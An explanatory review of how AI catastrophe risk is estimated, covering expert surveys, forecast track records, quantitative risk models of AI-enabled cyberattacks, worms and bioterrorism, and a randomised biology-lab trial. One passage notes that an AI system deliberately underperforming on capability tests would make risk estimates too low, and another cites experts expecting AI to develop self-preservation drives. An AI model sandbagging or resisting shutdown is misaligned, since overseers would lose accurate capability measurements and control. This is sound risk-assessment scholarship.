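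### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. AI Impacts reports that the University College London survey had a response rate of only 4%, though it is not a neutral judge of a rival survey. With rates this low, the results depend on people's reasons for replying, which differ. When AI Impacts later asked people why they had declined, only twelve answered, but two of them said they had declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

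Selection is much stronger in the survey of safety leaders. Their median was five times that of the 2023 researchers, even though their question had a deadline of 2100, which should, if anything, lower the estimate. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk already think the risk deserves their time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows the same effect in a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to attend, but the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

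On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about AI's potential, since optimism is a reason to join the field.

Disagreement among experts seems to reflect two different pictures of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that some saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, while others saw it as closer to a new species, likely to develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that survival and power are useful for almost any goal, or knew only its name.

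Field suggests that better explanations of such ideas would help. That may be right, but the survey cannot show that reading the literature causes worry, because people who are already worried are also more likely to read it. The survey also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

Researchers' opinions may have shifted since 2023, when about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower global AI progress and 38% preferred faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, the samples and questions differ, and support for slowing down doesn't show how likely researchers think disaster is. Individual researchers' public estimates of that likelihood are even less informative.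 Those in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) range from just over 10% to 70%, with different deadlines and conditions.

### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP's forecasts for a global catastrophe are conditional on the pace of AI progress. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and by 2100 at 2% and 10%. For the period up to 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%, so the chance is about twelve times higher in the rapid scenario, compared with five times higher for the two later dates.

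Quoting only the 10% exaggerates what the experts said, and quoting only the 2% does the reverse. To combine them, one needs the probability of each scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in an earlier survey gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle scenario is somewhere between 2% and 10%, the overall chance by 2100 is

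0.28 × 2% + 0.23 × 10% + 0.49 × (2% to 10%) ≈ 4% to 8%.

This figure is only a rough guide, because it mixes averages with medians and combines answers from different dates. One reader has also argued that the summary misreported the scenario probabilities. The figure is close to AI Impacts' 5%, but the two are for different outcomes, since a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave over seven billion people alive.

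In the rapid-progress scenario, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% of the total risk in the slow-progress scenario.

Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* why conditional forecasts cannot quite show that rapid progress would multiply the danger by five. Suppose forecasters expect a weak economy in 2027 if the opposition wins the 2026 election. They may think that the opposition would damage the economy, or that an economy already in trouble would help the opposition win. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may differ from a slow one in other ways, such as fiercer competition between countries. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the added risk.

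LEAP's cybercrime forecasts contain a hint of this. Losses reported to the FBI were almost US$21 billion in 2025, and the median expert forecasts for these losses were as follows.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | US$25 billion | US$31 billion |
| 2028 | US$35 billion | US$50 billion |
| 2031 | US$46 billion | US$70 billion |

The two columns already differ by US$6 billion in 2026, although the experts answered in the middle of that year. AI progress in the remaining months could hardly cause a gap that large. More likely, some experts took rapid progress as a sign that things were already worse than they appeared.

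Both columns also imply that losses will grow more slowly. If losses kept doubling every three years, as they roughly did between 2022 and 2025, they would reach about US$84 billion in 2031, more than the median forecast even for rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, however, the experts saw a one-in-four chance of losses of US$93 billion or more. Many expected deepfakes and personalised messages to make fraud easier, and old systems and human habits to hold defenders back.

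### Two panels that seem to contradict each other

LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050, compared with 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public. An event that killed 50 people would be enough to count. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031, which implies a roughly 16% chance of one by then (0.62 × 0.25).

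The Delphi panel gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to catastrophic harm by September 2030 from "dangerous capabilities" alone, such as AI's ability to deceive people or design weapons. But a disaster that kills at least 50 people should be much more likely than one that kills a million, because any disaster that kills a million also kills at least 50.

Part of the conflict may come from the multiplication. The Forecasting Research Institute's wording doesn't make clear whether "one in four" is the chance that an event happens by 2031 if it happens by 2050, or the overall chance that it happens by 2031. In the second case, LEAP's figure is 25% and no multiplication is needed. Even in the first case, multiplying medians is crude. For example, three experts might give 30%, 62% and 90% for an event by 2050, and 10%, 50% and 25% for it happening by 2031 if it happens by 2050. Multiplying the medians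 gives about 16%, but multiplying each expert's own answers gives 3%, 31% and 22.5%, with a median of 22.5%. With other numbers, multiplying the medians could give too high a figure instead.

The definitions also differ, because the Delphi study counted intangible harm, which LEAP's event does not cover. Panellists may have had the collapse of democracy in mind when they gave 18% to the centralisation of power. This difference explains less about the 21% they gave to weapons and cyberattacks, where the obvious harms are deaths and damage. LEAP asked separately about democracy, and its experts did not expect a worldwide collapse by 2030. Even with rapid progress, they gave only about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Both studies use the same monetary figure, US$100 billion, so the Delphi harm is larger in deaths but not necessarily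 in dollars.

The Delphi figure is also for a future in which governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks, while LEAP's experts could allow for new safeguards in their forecasts. When Saeri and colleagues asked the panel to assume "pragmatic" safeguards, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%.

The Delphi study's format probably matters more than any of this. Panellists divided 100 points among five levels of severity, so someone with no idea who divided them equally would put 20 on catastrophe. The published figures are means, which a few alarmed panellists can raise, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. These effects would push up the estimate for every risk, however mundane, and the results fit that pattern, with all 24 risks staying above 5% even with safeguards.

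The risk categories in the Delphi study also overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Adding the percentages for just the five risks with the highest average severity would give 90%, but nobody on the panel made that estimate. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask about that chance and the risks are probably correlated.

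The estimates are closer together for much larger disasters. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2030. LEAP's conditional medians for a similar toll are 0.08% and 1%.

### How accurate earlier forecasts were

It is too early to score forecasts for 2100, but the outcomes of many short-term predictions by the same kinds of people are now known. The largest test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions with known outcomes.

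The participants badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and domain experts had given 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

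Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. This is a reason to take seriously the US$84 billion in cybercrime losses that the recent trend implies.

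The organisers had hoped to learn whose opinions about the distant future deserve more trust, but they found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk. The forecasters' short-term accuracy therefore gives little help in choosing between a 0.1% and a 10% estimate. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In October 2026, *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

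Todd, a LEAP panel member who expected faster AI progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of LEAP's experts that opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. According to Todd, AI had already nearly matched that forecast in April, reaching three hours.

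The Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, are the clearest example of AI apparently outpacing forecasts. AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 thought that AI would need another 27 years to solve a problem of that kind. In a follow-up survey in December 2024, the median estimate was about 2054. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at 5%, according to Alexander. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

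These examples are not a random sample, and other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared predictions for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for software engineering and computer use were also fairly close. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because hacking is one of the more direct routes from capability to harm. In contrast, the *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, as its own forecasters found.

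People who underestimated AI's progress should now raise their estimates of catastrophe somewhat. If rapid progress has become more likely, LEAP's 10% deserves more weight than it did, and its 2% deserves less. But Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. They have been wrong mainly about what AI can do, and a capable system is only the first step toward society-wide harm.

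### Belief and plausibility

Even an honest and careful expert may struggle to express an opinion about AI catastrophe as a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that one number mixes up uncertainty from randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, with uncertainty from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides.

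If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, how likely is a star on the next roll?

- If you count only the sides known to have a star, the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome.
- If you rule out only the sides known to be blank, the answer is 4/6. This is *Plausibility*, or what remains possible after you remove the evidence against.
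- If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the answer is 1/3. This is the ordinary probability estimate.

All three are reasonable answers to slightly different questions. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and it disappears once you have seen every side.

For AI, Lohn suggests writing an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C / (C + N). In the die example, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, so the formula gives the correct probability, 1/3.

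Suppose two experts both say that the probability of extinction by 2100 is 25%. The first has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and claims to know everything relevant, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25%, and the remaining doubt is pure chance. The second has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] and almost no evidence in either direction, so Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. A survey would record the same answer from both, but the first gives a government reason to protect against a known danger, while the second is mostly a reason to find out more and perhaps to take precautions in the meantime.

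The same arithmetic can make a disagreement look smaller. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only over how much evidence there is against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them for triplets. Descriptions of the two groups suggest that they did disagree about the evidence for catastrophe. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving others to extinction and was more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

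The triplets have problems too, because the probability becomes very unstable when ignorance is high. If the second expert's N fell from 0.003 to 0.001, a change too small for anyone to notice in their own thinking, the probability would jump from 25% to 50%.

Combining experts' opinions is also difficult. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined Belief of 32%, because two independent pieces of evidence support catastrophe and none count against it. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Analysts must decide which interpretation is right and whether the experts are independent or have read the same articles.

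Lohn acknowledges these limits and that the new numbers are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". The practical recommendation is that anyone who asks an expert for the probability of an AI catastrophe should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it.

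## Risk models that estimate deaths and losses

Risk modellers split a harm into steps, estimate a number for each and combine the numbers into expected deaths or losses per year. This makes their reasoning visible, unlike a single probability of catastrophe. Engineers have long used this method for nuclear power stations and aircraft. American aviation rules, for example, require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers' safety policies mostly set limits on what an AI system can do, such as solving a certain kind of hacking task. A risk model can estimate how much harm to expect from that ability.

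### The six steps

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, describe a six-step procedure for modeling AI risk. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They think it would also suit biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but don't claim this for diffuse harms such as lost jobs.

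1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack, such as a criminal gang that holds a hospital's data to ransom. The categories that Murray and colleagues use for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they drop the implausible ones and favour those that are common or where AI seems likely to help most.
2. Split each scenario into factors. There are usually four: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success splits further, because an attack has several stages and must get through all of them.
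3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the risk without AI. Modellers take it from base rates, past incidents and the judgement of specialists.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do. In practice these are benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and work for any model. Trials with people give fuller evidence but are expensive and soon out of date, and reports of AI incidents are still too few.
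5. Ask experts to link the indicators to the factors. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to get through one stage of an attack if its AI could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Experts answer for about five levels of difficulty, discuss their answers and revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between.
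6. Combine the answers by repeated random sampling, known as Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible losses, with some more probable than others.

These models express uplift as additional deaths or dollars lost.

The hardest choice is how finely to split the scenario into steps. Small steps are easier to judge and to match with a benchmark, but every split can leave out a route to success that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Fine detail also takes time, and one scenario can take specialists up to a month of part-time work.

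### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10 criminal groups each attempt a certain attack 0.5 times a year (once every two years), that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success does US$5 billion of damage. The expected loss is

10 × 0.5 × 0.02 × US$5 billion = US$0.5 billion a year.

No single year's loss would be close to that average. With five attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. The loss would therefore be zero in about nine years out of ten, and US$5 billion or more in the other one.

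Now suppose that AI doubles three of the four factors.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% |
| Damage per success | US$5 billion | US$5 billion |
| Expected loss per year | US$0.5 billion | US$4 billion |

The expected loss rises eightfold, although no single factor more than doubles. A safety test that measures one ability at a time could miss most of the increase.

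Uncertainty multiplies in the same way, so a tenfold range in each of two factors produces a hundredfold range in the result. If the chance of success without AI could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the damage anywhere from US$1 billion to US$10 billion, the estimated loss ranges from US$50 million to US$5 billion a year.

Random sampling narrows that range somewhat, because two independent factors are rarely at their extremes together. If values are spread evenly across each range on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the simulated losses fall between about US$100 million and US$2.4 billion, a 23-fold range. But the errors may not be independent, since an expert who overrates hackers' chances of success may also overrate the damage they do. Murray and colleagues allow for this by using the same expert's estimates for all the factors in a simulated run. They do not model the link between the chance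 of success and the number of attackers, although an easier attack would probably attract more people.

### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine scenarios, using two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. In seven of the nine, the best AI available at the time raised the expected loss above the baseline. The estimates rose significantly further for an AI system that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. All four factors contributed, though their importance varied between scenarios. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse.

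Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario. For the others, the researchers had an AI model play the part of various cybersecurity specialists. These simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but they often predicted much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, so their estimates of total risk were lower too. The gap widened as the assumed AI became more capable. At those higher capability levels, the human experts also disagreed with one another most, while the simulated experts gave especially confident estimates.

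This confidence is not reassuring, because the simulated experts are all one AI model playing different roles, so their opinions are not independent. In their description of the method, Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts' answers stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other when the researchers switched between benchmarks that test similar skills. But consistent answers could still all contain the same error.

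The researchers also tested how carefully a human reviewer read the baseline figures. They secretly altered three of twelve probabilities and their explanations, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and did not show that the other nine figures were right.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The seven-out-of-nine result relies largely on simulated experts, so it is modest evidence that AI was already adding to cyber risk and weak evidence of how much it was adding.

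### WannaCry and NotPetya

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, model worms that lock or destroy data. Their reference cases are two attacks from 2017, which they consider plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

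WannaCry, apparently a North Korean attempt to raise money, infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, including many in English hospitals. A researcher then found that its makers had left in a "kill switch" and used it to stop most of the damage. NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and infected about 670,000 computers.

Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about US$1 billion for WannaCry and US$10 billion for NotPetya, but these figures are rough. The NotPetya estimate relies mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who counted US$1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and US$7.3 billion at businesses further down their supply chains. They left out Ukrainian companies, although three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. On the other hand, some of the lost sales probably went to competitors, which reduces the loss to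 society. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national economy, gives only US$2.6 billion worldwide.

The cost of WannaCry is even harder to estimate. Published estimates for the English health service alone range from £5.9 million to £92 million. Halstead and Righetti reach their upper estimate for the whole attack, US$4 billion, by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, so the damage figures for the two attacks are not fully independent.

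Two cases are enough to prove that a worm can do billions of dollars of damage within days, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this will happen. Halstead and Righetti count two such attacks between 2009 and 2025, or about 13% a year, with average damage of around US$1 billion a year. Even if the attacks were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about one every 66 years to one every two years. They were not independent, because both used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017.

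The cases are even weaker evidence about the worst that could happen. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst version of either attack could have cost around US$100 billion, and they use US$150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today. They note that the insurance market Lloyd's put the cost of similar attacks at US$85 billion to US$193 billion. They reject a much higher figure extrapolated from WannaCry, whose infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours before the researcher intervened. Thirteen more hours at that rate would have meant 444 million infected computers and, at the same cost per computer, US$3.9 trillion in damage. They argue that vulnerable computers would have run out, owners would have disconnected their networks, and a company that has to close when 10% of its computers fail loses little more when the rest fail.

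### GovAI's model of computer worms

The worm model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, Halstead and Righetti multiply the chance that its members can launch a major worm within a year by the chance that at least one of them would want to. If the five results are p₁ to p₅, the chance of an attack from any class is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

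Multiplying the annual chance of the first major attack by the damage it would cause gives the expected loss from that attack. For example, a 20% chance and US$10 billion in damage would give an expected loss of US$2 billion a year.

With AI, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly US$1 billion to US$10 billion a year under two assumptions. The first is that, by the end of 2025, a study has found that frontier AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers, working full-time for three months, to build the powerful break-in tools such worms need. The second is that anyone can download the AI without safeguards.

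As a cross-check, Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters for overall estimates for 2026. These were the median answers.

| Estimate for 2026 | Group | Without further AI progress | With the assumed AI ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least US$10 billion | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | US$15 billion | US$67 billion |
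| | Superforecasters | US$10 billion | US$33 billion |

The chance of a very costly attack thus roughly triples, and expected damage rises two- to fivefold. But these figures come from one round of a small pilot survey, with thirteen superforecasters and eight experts, and two of the experts answered only a shortened version. Halstead and Righetti had recruited the experts based on availability, and some had commented on drafts of the report. With so few experts, one person changing their mind could noticeably move the median.

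The first column also conflicts with history. Its expected damage of US$10 billion to US$15 billion a year without further AI progress is at least ten times the average since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti call it implausible. The estimates for extreme losses may partly explain the gap. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance that worms would do between US$1 trillion and US$10 trillion of damage in the year. If a typical loss in that range is US$3 trillion, that chance adds US$3 billion a year to expected damage, three times the historical average. The same groups' answers about attacks costing US$10 billion or more imply much lower baseline losses from the first attack, about US$2.4 billion a year for experts and US$1 billion for superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti give those figures more weight.

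The ratios may be more reliable than the dollar amounts, since someone who overestimates both amounts by the same factor still gets the ratio right. But the ratios apply only if AI reaches the ability the survey assumed. The median expert expected this in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into working attacks. Halstead and Righetti now consider the survey's dates conservative. When they finished the report, nobody had publicly released a model of that class without strong safeguards, so they judged that the condition had not been met. They could not rule out that such a release would meet it.

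### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models only the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model has six factors: how many people have a given level of scientific training, what share of them could produce a dangerous virus, how many the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

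The AI scenario assumes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can produce a virus of a certain complexity. It also assumes that AI gives satisfactory help with planning an attack and that nobody introduces new safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The table shows central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

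| Estimate | Source | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| | Reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year | Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| | Reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti's central estimates differ by 12,000 deaths a year. He values that difference at about US$100 billion, or roughly US$8 million per death. If AI also helped people identify new viruses, the expected number of deaths would rise to 50,000 a year, with a range from 3,000 to almost a million.

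The figure of 12,000 additional deaths a year is a long-run average, not a forecast for each year. At a 1% annual risk, such an epidemic would occur in about one year out of 100, and Righetti's central estimate is that it would kill 2.5 million people. The chance of at least one epidemic in a decade would rise from about 1.5% to nearly 10%.

How likely people are to try making a virus may be both the most important factor and the hardest to measure. In the AI scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. This is mainly because most of the newly able people are not specialists, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to try. His baseline rate of attempts is about 3 in 10 million a year for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and 3 in 100 million for science and engineering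 graduates. No survey or police record could confirm rates that low. Expected deaths are directly proportional to these rates, so if all of them were ten times lower, the 12,000 additional deaths would become 1,200.

The reviewers' similar answers provide only limited support, because they were responding to Righetti's analysis and may have stayed close to it. For the worm survey, he and Halstead withheld their own estimates to avoid this effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a larger panel of 46 experts and 22 forecasters gave overall probabilities for a human-caused epidemic.

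### Opinions, defenders and multiplied errors

A model that splits one guess into six smaller ones keeps the arithmetic consistent, but its result is still a guess. Some inputs come from data, such as the number of science graduates or the cost of a past attack, but the inputs that determine AI's effect are mostly opinions. Righetti acknowledges the problem, citing Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, two researchers who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

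Another objection is that defenders will adapt. The worm model leaves out any help that AI gives defenders, and the nine cyber models link each benchmark score to a fixed level of risk, even if defences later improve. History suggests that adaptation matters. Of the 17 major worms in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use, 13 struck before 2005, and many of those were created by individual hackers. Microsoft responded with better email filters and regular security updates, which it later switched on by default. Worms by low-skilled attackers then disappeared from the dataset.

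That adaptation took years, however, and the worm model covers only one year. Halstead and Righetti expect new AI hacking abilities to favour attackers for the first two weeks to three months, because AI can write fixes quickly but users are slow to install them. They think the longer-term effect is unclear. The objection is therefore much stronger against using these models to predict losses in 2035 than against using them to estimate losses in the months after an AI release.

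Errors multiply in these models, so the published ranges are wide. The top of Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI is about 250 times the bottom. Some errors will cancel out, but Murray and colleagues identify several that all push their estimates down. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, so they probably underestimate the total when a few extreme attacks cause much of the harm. Their scenarios also favour familiar attacks over new ones. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, every risk model that relies on the test score will produce estimates that are too low.

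### Checking the numbers

Modellers reply that without explicit numbers people would rely on intuition, which has the same weaknesses but makes them harder to see. With numbers, people can at least see where they disagree. In the worm study, for example, the authors, the experts and the superforecasters broadly agreed on the size of the total risk but disagreed about which attackers it would come from. The type of attacker matters for policy because respondents thought safeguards on AI models would mainly hinder less skilled attackers.

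Explicit numbers also make a model's predictions testable, whereas a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is too vague to refute. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, Murray and colleagues would count this as significant evidence against the model and a reason to review its estimates.

So far, only baseline estimates have been checked against actual losses. Halstead and Righetti compared their baseline with past damage from computer worms and, as a result, put little weight on one set of survey answers. None of the three teams reports checking its estimate of AI's own effect against later losses. Murray and colleagues describe such checks as future work and hope to publish predictions for trials of AI-assisted hacking before the results are known.

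Testing these models against yearly losses would take many years because the disasters are rare. Suppose AI raised the annual chance of a US$10 billion worm attack from 5% to 15%, as the superforecasters thought it might. There would still be a 20% chance of ten years without an attack, compared with 60% if the annual chance had stayed at 5%. In the bioterrorism model, a decade without an epidemic is about 90% likely with AI's help and 98.5% likely without it, so a decade without one would be barely any evidence about whether AI had raised the risk.

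The worm forecasts for 2026 also can't be scored against what happened, because one set assumes that AI stopped improving in 2025 and the other assumes a study result that never appeared. Loss records are unreliable too. At a US congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from a single worm, SoBig, ranged from US$500 million to US$30 billion. With estimates that far apart, a real tenfold increase in losses could go unnoticed unless the same people measured losses in the same way every year.

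Common crimes offer a better test. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that, once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks in which it locks a victim's data and also threatens to publish it. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track attacks to notice. Even then, it would be hard to prove that AI was the cause, because AI and criminals' tactics are changing at the same time.

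Researchers can test a model's assumptions before they can test the losses it predicts. For example, Righetti's higher estimate applies only if a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work.

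## Controlled trials with people: dangerous biology and persuasion

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to work with or without AI. This matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. If biology students who use chatbots do better in the laboratory, the chatbots may have helped them, or keen students may both work harder and try more new tools. With random assignment, students who are keen, experienced or steady-handed are equally likely to land in either group, so any difference between the groups' results comes from AI or chance.

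No trial can measure a catastrophe directly. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus and release it. Real attempts are also too rare to observe in a trial. Righetti's bioterrorism model assumes that people with a doctorate in laboratory biology make attempts so rarely that researchers would have to follow more than three million of them for a year to expect one. Researchers also have no second society without AI to compare with ours. Trials therefore use stand-ins, such as a virus that doesn't cause disease, an opinion about welfare policy or a donation out of a £1 bonus.

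### Novices in a real laboratory

In the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Righetti is one of the trial's two senior authors.

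Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. Participants then worked alone, without instructions from staff, in 39 four-hour sessions. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

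The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, so a ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. It was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

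The secondary outcomes were somewhat more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who had attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). But with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

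The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than the control group. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group. AI seems to have helped novices start the tasks and get further through them, although it did not visibly help them finish.

A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. But it uses much more of the data, and the best single reading of the trial is probably that AI gave a modest benefit.

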